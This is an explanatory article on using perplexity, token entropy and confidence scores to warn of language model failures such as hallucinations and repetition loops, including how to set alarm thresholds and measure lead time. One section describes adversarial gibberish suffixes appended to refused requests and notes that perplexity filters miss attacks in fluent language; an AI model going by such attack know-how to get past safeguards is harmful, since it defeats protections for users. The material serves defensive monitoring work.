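# Perplexity and Confidence as Early-Warning Signals for Language Model Failures

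## What perplexity measures and what counts as a warning

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is lower when the model gave higher probabilities to the tokens that actually followed. Researchers mostly use perplexity to compare models, but engineers also propose using it and several related scores as an alarm, because a sudden change in a number the model already computes may show that an output is going wrong. The alarm's usefulness depends on what causes the change and whether it comes before or after the failure.

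### From token probabilities to perplexity

Write $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ for the probability that a model gives to token $x_i$ after reading all the tokens before it. Multiplying these values along a text gives the probability of the whole text, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, explain in their textbook treatment. The product shrinks with every token and soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so programs add logarithms instead. The negative log-probability of a single token is

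$$n_i = -\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

It is zero for a token with probability 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Perplexity is the exponential of its average over the $N$ tokens of a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i\right)$$

Suppose a text has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their negative log-probabilities are 0.693, 1.386, 0.223 and 2.303, which average 1.151. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, 3.16. It can also be calculated directly from the probabilities, which multiply to 0.01. The inverse of 0.01 is 100, and the fourth root of 100 is also 3.16.

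Half of the total in this example comes from the last token. Without it, the perplexity would be 2.15. If the same token appeared among 99 others with a probability of 0.8 each, the perplexity would be 1.28 instead of 1.25, a difference few people would notice. An average over a long response can therefore hide a token that should trigger a warning.

Perplexity can be read as an effective number of choices. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, notes that a model that puts 0.25 on every correct token has a perplexity of 4, a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has a perplexity of $V$. He adds that this is only an intuition, since the number of plausible candidates varies greatly between positions. Jurafsky and Martin use a toy language of three colour words, in which a model that gives each colour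 a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any test text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", although three words remain possible at every step.

The number belongs to a model, a text and a way of measuring, all together. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page of software documentation, shows how much the last of these matters. The older model GPT-2 can read only 1,024 tokens at once, so a longer text has to go through in pieces. Cutting a standard test text into separate pieces gives a perplexity of 19.44. Letting the pieces overlap by half, so that most tokens have more context before them, gives 16.44 for the same model on the same text. The tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, also changes the result, because it changes what the model has to predict. For comparisons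 between tokenisers, *Byte Language Models* (2026) divides the total by the length of the text in bytes:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{mean negative log-probability}}{\ln 2}$$

If the four tokens above took up 20 bytes, the result would be 0.33 bits per byte. An alarm threshold copied from one setup to another will probably be wrong.

Negative log-probability depends on which token came next. Token entropy does not. It measures how widely the model spread its probability over the whole vocabulary before any choice:

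$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \ln p(v \mid x_{<i})$$

If a model assigns probability 0.9 to one token and 0.1 to another, the entropy at that position is 0.325 whichever token it writes, but the negative log-probability is 0.105 for the likely token and 2.303 for the unlikely one. Low entropy with a high negative log-probability means that the model concentrated its probability on something other than the token it wrote, while high entropy means that the probability was spread across many tokens. Both scores, like perplexity, are likelihood signals, meaning that a program can compute them from the model's token probabilities alone.

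### Confidence, calibration and AUROC

Confidence is the probability that a model gives to its own output, for one token or for a whole answer. It is tempting to read it as the probability of being right. That reading is safe only if the model has good calibration, meaning that its confidence agrees with its share of correct answers. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, state the condition as

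$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Of all the answers with a confidence of 0.7, then, 70% should be correct. The usual test sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more. The result is the expected calibration error.

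Current models do not meet the condition. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The excess was larger on hard tasks, where users most need a warning, while the models were underconfident on the easiest tasks.

Good calibration alone does not make a good alarm. Finlay and colleagues give the example of a model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. If it is right 70% of the time and always gives 0.7, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong. An alarm needs to rank failing responses above healthy ones, and the standard measure of ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly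 chosen failing response gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The always-0.7 model has an AUROC of 0.5. A model with a confidence of 0.99 on every right answer and 0.95 on every wrong one is very badly calibrated but has an AUROC of 1, because a threshold between the two values would flag every wrong answer and no right ones.

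The meaning of confidence also depends on when it is measured. Before a model starts to answer, confidence can only be an estimate of how often it would answer such a question correctly, while afterward it can be an estimate of whether this particular answer is right. Finlay and colleagues treat these as different quantities and train each against its own target. Low confidence before answering may be a reason to send the question elsewhere, but it can't locate an error because there is no text yet.

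### Three kinds of perplexity monitoring

The phrase "perplexity monitoring" covers three practices that share a formula and little else.

Input scoring applies the formula to text that the model reads but did not write. Since only the text varies, a rise in perplexity means that the new text is less like the model's training data, which is not in itself a failure. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) uses input scoring to look for unusual research in scientific abstracts. In one abstract, the phrase "distortions-sensitive" was merely rare, but Meta's Llama-3-8B gave its first token a probability of about two in a million, a negative log-probability of 13.1.

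Security engineers also use perplexity to detect attacks. Some attacks on language models rely on strings that a search program has found by trial and error, and these strings often look like gibberish. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter that scores the part of the input an attacker could control, either whole or in short windows, and refuses the request if perplexity is too high. Code, web addresses and mathematics also score high and cause false alarms. A low score doesn't guarantee safety, because the filter misses attacks written in ordinary, readable sentences.

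Output scoring applies the formula to the text that the model is writing. Here the model supplies both the probabilities and the tokens, which makes the score harder to interpret. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a result that clears up part of the difficulty. If a model samples a long text from its own probabilities, the logarithm of the text's perplexity converges to the average token entropy along the way:

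$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i \;\longrightarrow\; 0$$

Over a long text, the perplexity of a model's own output rises when many continuations are plausible and falls when few are. The formula takes no account of whether the text is true. The match between log perplexity and average entropy also holds only for long texts sampled without adjusting the model's probabilities. Over a dozen tokens, the two can differ by chance, and many systems favour likelier tokens, which pushes log perplexity below the entropy.

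Output perplexity does not always rise when a model is given unfamiliar input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise BBC news articles, then gave it documents from other sources and measured how well the perplexity of its summaries separated those documents from BBC ones. The AUROC was 0.909 for stories from the forum Reddit, but 0.424 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The second figure is worse than chance, because the model tended to have lower perplexity on these articles than on BBC ones. It often failed on CNN articles by giving "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. The models are old, but the experiment shows why nobody should assume in advance that problems raise perplexity. Perplexity also falls in repetition loops, where a model writes the same passage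 again and again.

Checkpoint tracking compares versions of a model on the same text. During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and measure each one's perplexity on held-out text, which the model never trains on. For OLMo 3, an open model, this text was a set of 18,523 documents from web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other sources. Because the text is fixed, any change in perplexity comes from the model, provided that the measuring procedure stays the same too. Lower perplexity means that the later checkpoint predicts this kind of text better. If perplexity rises instead, the model may have begun to memorise its training data, in which case perplexity on the training data keeps falling.

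*EngGPT2* (2026) reports a healthy run of this sort. Perplexity on English and Italian reference texts fell steadily through the first three phases of training, while accuracy rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that lower perplexity can reflect greater confidence without greater accuracy.

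### Onset and the three jobs of a monitor

To judge an alarm, we need to know when the failure began. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) covers failures that start at a specific token, such as a response that turns harmful, makes an unsupported claim or falls into a loop. Responses that contain the failure count as failed, and the rest count as healthy. The onset is the position of the failure's first token. For a training run, the counterpart is the first checkpoint where the failure is present.

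The definition leaves room for judgement about when a failure begins. De Negri and colleagues, in their study of loops, place the onset at the first token of the first loop, before a reader could see that anything will repeat. If they had used the first visible repeat instead, every alarm in the study would have looked earlier. A claim that a monitor gives twenty tokens of warning therefore means little unless the reader knows how the onset was chosen. For some faults, such as an answer that leaves out something important, it is hard to identify any onset.

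A monitor consists of a score and a threshold, and it can do three jobs. Response classification labels a finished response as failed or not. Failure detection raises an alarm during the failure, and early warning raises one before the failure begins. A made-up example shows how much these jobs can differ. Someone asks a model for a library's opening hours, and the answer starts sensibly and then turns to nonsense. For simplicity, each word is one token, and the score is the average negative log-probability of the last three tokens.

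| Position | Token | Negative log-probability | Average of last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0.6 | – |
| 2 | library | 0.3 | – |
| 3 | opens | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 4 | at | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | nine | 1.1 | 0.60 |
| 6 | and | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 7 | closes | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 8 | at | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 9 | lamp | 5.0 | 1.83 |
| 10 | fjord | 7.0 | 4.03 |
| 11 | under | 6.0 | 6.00 |
| 12 | seventy | 6.5 | 6.50 |

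The onset is token 9. Suppose that the average never exceeds 1.5 in healthy answers to similar questions, and that an engineer sets the threshold at 2. The monitor is a perfect classifier, because the highest score in this response is 6.50, far above the healthy range. It is also a very good detector, with an alarm at token 10 and at every token after it. But it gives no advance warning, because the lead, the number of tokens from the onset to the first alarm, is +1 and would have to be negative. Lowering the threshold does not help, because the average never rose above 0.80 before the onset, well inside the healthy range, and was falling just before the failure, to 0.47.

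Real monitors can also have a high AUROC without giving early warning. De Negri and colleagues included a deliberately crude rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches its token limit. Since every loop in their data ran to that limit, the rule had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on each of three models, but it never fired before a loop began. They also cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients for a dangerous reaction to infection. Much of its apparent predictive ability came from cases that doctors had already noticed. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 on those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, on those made before clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion.

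The timing matters because a language model generates one token at a time, each based on all the text before it. Before the onset, a system can prevent the failure by stopping the response, steering it or drawing a different continuation. After the onset, the model continues from text that includes the faulty tokens, and if the words appear on screen as they are generated, the user has already read some of them. The system can still limit the damage by cutting the response and starting again, and if it holds text back for a moment, the user may never see the fault. Starting again does not undo an action that the tokens have already triggered, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

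## Choosing a likelihood signal, and the case for using one

Likelihood signals are attractive mainly because they require little extra work. A model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one, so the raw numbers are available as soon as the response is finished. Turning them into a score requires no labelled examples of failure, no second model to judge the text, and often no further run of the first model. Labels are needed only to set the threshold or test the alarm. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) reports that its score took about 80 microseconds per response, while a rival method, which has the model answer ten more times and compares the results, took at least 10 seconds.

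A likelihood signal takes little compute, but it is useful only if it is related to failure. The usual argument is that when a fact appeared many times in training, the model puts most of its probability on one continuation. When the model has learned little about a fact, it gives several names or dates similar probabilities, and the one it writes is more likely to be wrong. This argument fails for confident errors, and it does not guarantee that uncertainty rises early enough to help. Researchers have mostly tested it on hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the source material does not support.

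### How closely uncertainty tracks error

The score that Moslonka and colleagues timed is the entropy production rate. At each position it takes the $K$ likeliest tokens, adds up their contributions to the token entropy, and then averages over the $N$ tokens of the response:

$$\text{EPR}_K = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{i,k}\log_2 p_{i,k}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of the $k$-th most likely token at position $i$, and the base-2 logarithm gives a result in bits. The test used four open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters and trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Another model judged whether each answer matched the reference, and people agreed with that judge on 95.7% of 1,333 answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.746 to 0.814 across the four models, but only from 0.625 to 0.682 on a second dataset, WebQuestions.

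A trained version of the score learns from labelled answers how much weight to give each rank, and also uses the highest values in the response. It reached 0.820 to 0.858 on TriviaQA, the dataset it was trained on, and 0.648 to 0.732 on WebQuestions. Training improved results on both datasets but did not remove the drop from TriviaQA to WebQuestions.

Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, argue that averaging discards the order in which uncertainty rises and falls. Their detector treats the log-probabilities of 20 candidate tokens at each position as a time series. It adds five summaries for each position, such as the entropy among the tokens that the model did not choose. A small recurrent network, which reads the series step by step and retains information from earlier steps, then produces a single probability of hallucination. The network learned from about 60,000 labelled responses.

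| Signal | Test | Model supplying the probabilities | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy production rate | TriviaQA, trivia questions | Four models, 8–24 billion parameters | 0.746–0.814 |
| Entropy production rate | WebQuestions, general questions | The same four | 0.625–0.682 |
| Entropy production rate | Questions on a financial report, with or without the relevant pages | The same four | 0.731–0.910 |
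| HALT | HUB, ten groups of tasks from summaries to mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 |
| HALT | RAGTruth, answers based on supplied documents | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.707 |
| HALT | FAVA, knowledge questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.613 |
| HALT | SQuAD, questions on short passages | Llama 3.1 8B, own responses | 0.90 |
| HALT | CoQA, conversational questions | Llama 3.1 8B, own responses | 0.65 |
| HALT | XSUM, news summaries | Llama 3.1 8B, own responses | 0.59 |

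An AUROC of 0.72 means that in a random pair of one healthy and one failed response, the healthy one looks riskier 28% of the time. The correlation is real, but it is a weak basis for blocking text. The high values for the financial report come from 50 questions about a single document. They also measure how well the signal shows whether the model was given the right pages, which is easier to detect than an isolated wrong fact.

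In the first three HALT tests, Llama mostly scored text that other models had written, so the result shows how plausible Llama found a response. The model that wrote it may have been more or less certain. HALT also reads the response in both directions, so it can classify a response only once it is finished. An early-warning monitor must read only forward, and Shapiro and colleagues trained a version that does. Its macro-F1 was 0.600, against 0.670 for the full detector. (Macro-F1 balances missed failures against false alarms and gives the failed and healthy classes equal weight; 1 is perfect.) The best model that used only summary statistics for each response reached 0.430, so the forward-only version kept most of the benefit of using the order of the probabilities. A detector trained on one model can't be assumed to work as well on another. When the full detector, trained on Llama, was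 applied to probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540.

### The chosen token or the whole distribution

A builder first has to decide whether to score the probability of the token the model wrote or the entropy over all the candidates. The averages of the two scores converge over a long sampled text, so the choice matters most at single positions and in short answers. Entropy measures the uncertainty we would expect from the argument about learned facts, such as an even split between "1912" and "1913". The chosen token's probability is needed to detect unlucky draws, where the model gives one year a high probability but samples the other. These draws can't happen if the system always takes the likeliest token.

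Scores based on the chosen tokens often perform about as well as scores based on the whole distribution. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.825 for perplexity and 0.832 for average token entropy on Llama-2-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions. Using the whole distribution helped more on FELM, a set of 847 open-ended responses labeled for factual errors. The two scores that used it averaged 0.649 and 0.632 over three models, while the best score based on chosen tokens reached 0.596.

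The choice also depends on what the interface returns. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read the full distribution, but hosted models give less. According to Moslonka and colleagues, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for at most 20 candidates per token in 2025, while Mistral Small 3.1, for example, had a vocabulary of 131,072. The entropy production rate and HALT experiments both ran on vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models, which also returns up to 20. Other hosted interfaces return only text. Support can differ between two models from the same provider and can change with a new release, so a builder needs to check the current documentation for the exact model before choosing a score.

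Twenty candidates are usually enough. For Mistral Small 3.1, Moslonka and colleagues found that the ten likeliest tokens typically left out less than 0.0001 of the probability. If the model samples from its 50 likeliest tokens, the missing entropy is largest when that remainder spreads evenly over the other 40, and even then it comes to

$$0.0001 \times \left(\log_2 \frac{1}{0.0001} + \log_2 40\right) \approx 0.0019 \text{ bits}$$

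A split of 0.9 and 0.1 between two tokens has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the loss is negligible. Accordingly, the AUROC of their trained score levelled off at eight to ten candidates. HALT's macro-F1 rose from 0.593 with one candidate to 0.658 with ten, then slightly further to 0.670 with twenty.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random sampling is, is a smaller concern. Moslonka and colleagues note that vLLM and OpenAI's interface typically report the probabilities from before the temperature adjustment. A score computed from these probabilities measures the model's unadjusted uncertainty and stays comparable when a user lowers the temperature, although the tokens in the response may change.

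When an interface returns only text, an open model can process the response and compute its own probabilities, as Llama did in most of the HALT tests. The other option is to request several answers and compare them.

### Mean, minimum or moving window

Most published scores average over the whole response. Take one of 1,000 tokens in which 999 have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.001. Its perplexity is

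$$\exp\left(\frac{999 \times 0.01005 + 6.908}{1000}\right) \approx 1.017$$

Without the bad token, the response's perplexity would be 1.010 instead of 1.017. A response with no suspicious tokens, in which every token had a probability of 0.983, would also have a perplexity of 1.017, so no perplexity threshold can separate the two. The problem gets worse as a response grows, because the thousandth token moves a running average by only a thousandth of its distance from that average.

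The lowest token probability in the response exposes the bad token, which has a negative log-probability of 6.9 against 0.01 for its neighbours. But rare surnames, odd spellings and unusual ways of splitting a word also lower the minimum, and longer texts are more likely to contain one of these. If healthy text contains a token with probability below 0.001 once in every 5,000 tokens, an alarm at that level would go off in about 1% of healthy 50-token answers and 18% of healthy 1,000-token answers.

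A moving window is a compromise between the two. In the example above, any ten-token window that contains the bad token has a perplexity of 2.01, well above 1.010, while a 50-token window that contains it has a perplexity of only 1.16. Shorter windows react more sharply but are noisier. A window also suits a monitor that has to act while the model writes, because old text drops out of the score.

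Qiao and colleagues propose a very short window measured in words, since a fixed number of tokens may cover half a word or two whole ones. They average the token probabilities within each word to get $q_k$, average each pair of neighbouring words, and keep the lowest pair:

$$\text{risk} = -\ln \min_k \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}$$

A correct but rare name with a probability of 0.001, next to a word at 0.99, gives a pair average of 0.4955 and a risk of 0.70. Two neighbouring words at 0.05 each give a risk of 3.0. Minimum token probability would instead rank the rare name as riskier. The method assumes that real problems span more than one word, so it is less sensitive to an error in a single digit.

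On question answering, across four models and four datasets, the paired score beat perplexity by an average of 17.8 points of AUROC (a point is 0.01) and the minimum by 4.7. These figures depend on automatic labels, which have problems discussed below. The test on RAGTruth used human labels for 899 responses, many of them summaries or descriptions of data. The paired score again did best, but at 0.587 it was only a little better than chance. Perplexity (0.473) and the minimum (0.428) were slightly worse than chance. Shapiro and colleagues measured 0.630 for perplexity on RAGTruth's own test split, using probabilities from a newer model. Perplexity therefore ranged from below chance to moderately useful on the same benchmark, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure for it.

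### One response or several

All the scores so far measure uncertainty about words, while a user cares about uncertainty over facts. A model may hesitate between "Paris" and "It's Paris" without any doubt about the city. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by sampling several answers to the same question and grouping them by meaning. A second model does the grouping, and puts two answers together when each implies the other. The score is the entropy over the groups:

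$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\ln P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of probability that falls in group $c$, or more simply the share of the sampled answers. Ten differently worded answers that all name Paris form a single group and have a semantic entropy of 0, although entropy over the wordings would be 2.30. If seven answers name Paris, two Lyon and one Marseille, semantic entropy is 0.80.

Sampling multiplies the computation needed for each question. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) used the share of sampled answers that agree in meaning with the model's ordinary answer, a measure closely related to semantic entropy. Each question required one ordinary answer, ten sampled answers and a round of comparisons by the second model. The score also needs complete answers. A system can compute it before showing the user anything, which delays the response, but cannot update it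 token by token as the response appears.

Gabriel and Wang wanted to know how much of this information is present in a single answer from the start. They took the entropy of the 100 likeliest candidates at the first token with real content, skipping openings such as "Answer:", and rescaled it so that 1 means complete certainty:

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

AUROC averaged 0.820 for the first-token score and 0.793 for agreement in meaning, across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, which suggests that the first-token score, which takes less computation, matched agreement in meaning. Combining the two raised AUROC by 0.021 on average.

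The first-token score is unusually well suited to early warning because the entropy is available before the model chooses the first word of the answer, which is where a wrong short answer begins. But the result covers only short factual questions that the models answered from memory. In a long response, the first-token score is little help in predicting a mistake in the fifth paragraph. An interface limited to 20 candidates can't reproduce the score exactly, and Gabriel and Wang did not test fewer than 100.

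Other comparisons favour drawing several samples. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, averages AUROC over three question sets. Semantic entropy with ten samples scored 0.760 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.712 on Mistral 7B, while perplexity scored 0.725 and 0.570. The results in *HALT* vary by task. Semantic entropy reached 0.78 on CoQA, where HALT reached 0.65, but only 0.55 on SQuAD, where HALT reached 0.90. Agreement between samples measures stability, so a model that repeats the same false answer ten times gets a perfect score from any method based on it.

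### Scoring the prompt

Scoring the input can raise an alarm before the model writes anything, but high perplexity doesn't identify the cause. The prompt may be an attack, a kind of input the model hasn't been tested on, or something harmless like a table of part numbers.

The best-known use dates from 2023, when attackers began adding adversarial suffixes, which are strings of gibberish found by automated search, to requests that a model would otherwise refuse. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas measured the perplexity of such prompts with GPT-2 and found it extremely high. They also tested a wide range of ordinary prompts and concluded that a filter based on perplexity alone had a serious problem with false positives. A small classifier that used both perplexity and the number of tokens solved most of this problem on their data.

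Prompt length helps because an adversarial suffix is only part of a prompt, and the rest dilutes its effect on perplexity. Suppose an ordinary request of 200 tokens has an average negative log-probability of 3, and the attacker adds 20 tokens with an average of 9. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises from 20 to 35, which many harmless prompts would also have. The perplexity of a 20-token window over the suffix is about 8,100. Using a window makes the attack stand out, but it also makes any harmless code in the prompt stand out.

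When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary prompts will raise about 10,100 alarms per million prompts, of which 90 are real. Refusing every flagged prompt would then mostly block people who paste code. Sending flagged prompts to a slower check makes more sense, though the filter would still miss attacks written in fluent language.

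### Answer length and inflated results

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0 in a financial question-answering dataset with 15,443 pairs of answers. A method that only counted words would therefore appear to detect hallucinations. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, response length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding confidence, question type and one other feature raised it to 0.858. On narrow questions with uniformly short answers, though, the AUROC for length alone was 0.449.

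Answer length affects likelihood signals in several ways. The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token. At 0.9 per token, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a fifty-token answer 0.005, even if both are equally sound. Perplexity divides the log-probability by length, which should correct for this but doesn't reliably do so. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the correlation between perplexity and answer length was 0.84 for Llama and −0.42 for Mistral.

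The correctness labels can also be biased by length. Many studies label answers using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer. If the reference is one name, a correct answer in two full sentences scores badly and counts as wrong. A signal that rises with length will then appear to detect errors because both the signal and the label depend on length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that label mistakes unrelated to the signal add noise and pull AUROC toward 0.5, but favour no method. Mistakes that correlate with the signal shift its AUROC systematically, and more data does not correct the shift.

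The effect can be large. For Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, the AUROC of perplexity in *The Illusion of Progress* fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 when a language model judged the answers. This is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower value. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. In a check on 200 answers, chosen mostly from cases where the two labelling methods disagreed, the judge matched human readers far better than ROUGE-L did. The same problem applies to the question-answering results of Qiao and colleagues, who labelled answers by ROUGE-L and by similarity to a reference. Moslonka and colleagues used a judge, as did Gabriel and Wang, so their figures are less vulnerable to this problem.

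Researchers disagree about how well answer length predicts errors once the labels are better. *The Illusion of Progress* still found an AUROC of 0.693 for raw length on Mistral's answers, compared with 0.635 for perplexity. Santilli and colleagues, using four models and four datasets, found that length did well under word-overlap labels but came last under a model judge. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so each may be right about its own data, but a builder can't assume that either result will hold for another system.

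Comparing nearly identical statements removes the effect of length. *HD-NDEs* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o turned true statements into false ones by changing only a few words, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Six models then read both versions. Average token probability and average entropy had AUROCs between 0.451 and 0.612, close to chance. This is partly because the two versions share nearly all their tokens, so averaging hides the difference. Models may also behave differently when reading a sentence than when writing it. Still, the result suggests that these averages are a poor guide to truth when true and false statements have similar length and style.

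*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), the broadest re-evaluation so far, reported similar results. It tested 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks with three older open models, and included the number of tokens as a baseline. The link between uncertainty and hallucination was strong in some settings but often weak, and the ranking of the scores changed substantially with the task and the model. Some scores that require a lot of compute ranked responses in much the same order as scores that require little.

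A builder can check fairly easily whether a signal has any predictive value beyond that of answer length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) describes a control that sorts answers into bins by length and matches hallucinated and sound answers within each bin. After matching, length alone had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530 in all eight combinations of model and dataset, so any predictive power a likelihood signal has on those answers must come from something other than length. Gabriel and Wang instead controlled statistically for whether the answer was right. The correlation between their first-token score and answer length then nearly vanished on one dataset, but remained at about −0.18 for two of the three models on the other.

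## Setting the threshold and measuring how early an alarm comes

A likelihood signal gives a number at every token, and an engineer has to choose the threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. If the threshold is too low, healthy responses set off the alarm too often, and if it is too high, the monitor misses failures or catches them late. AUROC doesn't help with this choice because it summarises performance across all possible thresholds, while a deployed monitor uses only one.

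De Negri and colleagues designed a protocol called PREWARN, short for "pre-onset warning evaluation", that tests a monitor at the threshold it will have in use. It applies to any failure with an identifiable onset and any score that a program can compute during generation. As a procedure, it runs as follows:

1. Collect responses and divide them into a validation set and a test set. Label each response as failed or healthy, and mark the onset in every failed one.
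2. Choose a false-alarm budget, the largest share of healthy responses that may raise an alarm, and set the threshold on the healthy validation responses.
3. Freeze the threshold.
4. Run the monitor over the test responses token by token, recording every token whose score reaches the threshold.
5. Compare the alarms with the onsets.

### Labelling failures and onsets

Marking onsets takes the most work. For their study of repetition loops, De Negri and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three models. When they split the data, they kept all ten responses to a prompt in the same set, since near-copies in both sets would make the test too easy. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, then judged every response that reached the token limit and quoted the words where any loop began. They used the first token of the quotation as the onset.

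Four reviewers checked these labels on the test responses, with one reviewer per response. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the verdicts that a response had failed, but fewer of the onsets (74% for the Apertus model, 92% for Llama and 87% for Mistral). In ten Apertus responses, the judge had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. A late label makes the monitor look better than it is, because an alarm raised after the loop has started can then count as a warning. Nobody measured how often two reviewers would agree on an onset.

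Failures mislabeled as healthy also push the threshold too high. If 4 of 200 validation responses labeled healthy actually contain the failure, their high scores use up 4 of the 10 alarms that a 5% false-alarm budget allows. De Negri and colleagues accepted some of this error by counting a response as healthy if it looped for a while and then ended on its own.

### Setting the threshold on healthy responses

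A response raises an alarm if any of its tokens reaches the threshold, so only its highest score matters here. With $\mathcal{H}$ for the healthy validation responses, $s_t(r)$ for the score of response $r$ at token $t$, and $\beta$ for the budget, the threshold is the lowest $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\left|\{r \in \mathcal{H} : \max_t s_t(r) \ge \tau\}\right| \le \beta\,|\mathcal{H}|$$

With 200 healthy responses and a 5% budget, at most 10 may raise an alarm. The threshold has to lie just above the 11th-highest of the 200 maximum scores, because a threshold equal to that score would raise 11 alarms. If the 10th-highest maximum is 4.8 and the 11th is 4.6, any threshold above 4.6 and up to 4.8 keeps to the budget, and a value such as 4.61 gives the monitor the best chance of catching failures. If both are 4.6, neither response may raise an alarm and part of the budget goes unused. Higher scores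 have to mean higher risk, so a monitor that treats low entropy as the danger sign must first invert the entropy score.

Two hundred healthy responses determine the false-alarm rate only roughly. If new responses come from the same source and are independent of one another, the true rate at this threshold will be between about 3% and 8% in nine cases out of ten. With 2,000 healthy responses, the range narrows to 4.3% to 5.9%. Ten answers to the same prompt narrow the range less than ten answers to different prompts.

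A change in the kind of prompt can move the false-alarm rate much further. De Negri and colleagues tested activation probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states, at a 5% false-alarm budget. On prompts like those in the validation set, between 4.5% and 5.6% of healthy responses raised an alarm. On programming and medical questions from sources absent from that set, the rate was below 1%. The threshold was therefore stricter than intended for those questions, and some warnings were lost. Healthy responses are plentiful in any working system, so an engineer can check the rate separately for each kind of prompt and reset the threshold when the rate drifts.

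The right false-alarm budget depends on what an alarm triggers. Suppose 300 responses in 10,000 fail. At a 5% budget, a monitor that catches every failure may also flag 485 of the 9,700 healthy responses, so about 62% of its alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the system draw another continuation, but not if it interrupts the user. When a missed failure is worse than a false alarm, as with harmful content, PREWARN lets the engineer set the share of missed failures instead.

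The threshold and every other setting that affects the alarm, such as the length of a moving window, are chosen on validation data and then frozen. The choice between competing scores is also made on validation data, but AUROC is a poor guide for it. Among 27 ways of training a probe, the validation ranking by AUROC had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the test ranking by how much each probe flagged just before the onset. Ranking the probes on validation by how much they flagged just before the onset gave a correlation of 0.94.

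Some monitors raise an alarm only after several consecutive tokens have reached the threshold. This filters out isolated spikes, so the threshold can be lower within the same budget, but the alarm can't come until the run is complete. De Negri and colleagues tried runs of 16 and 64 tokens and found that the first alarm came no earlier.

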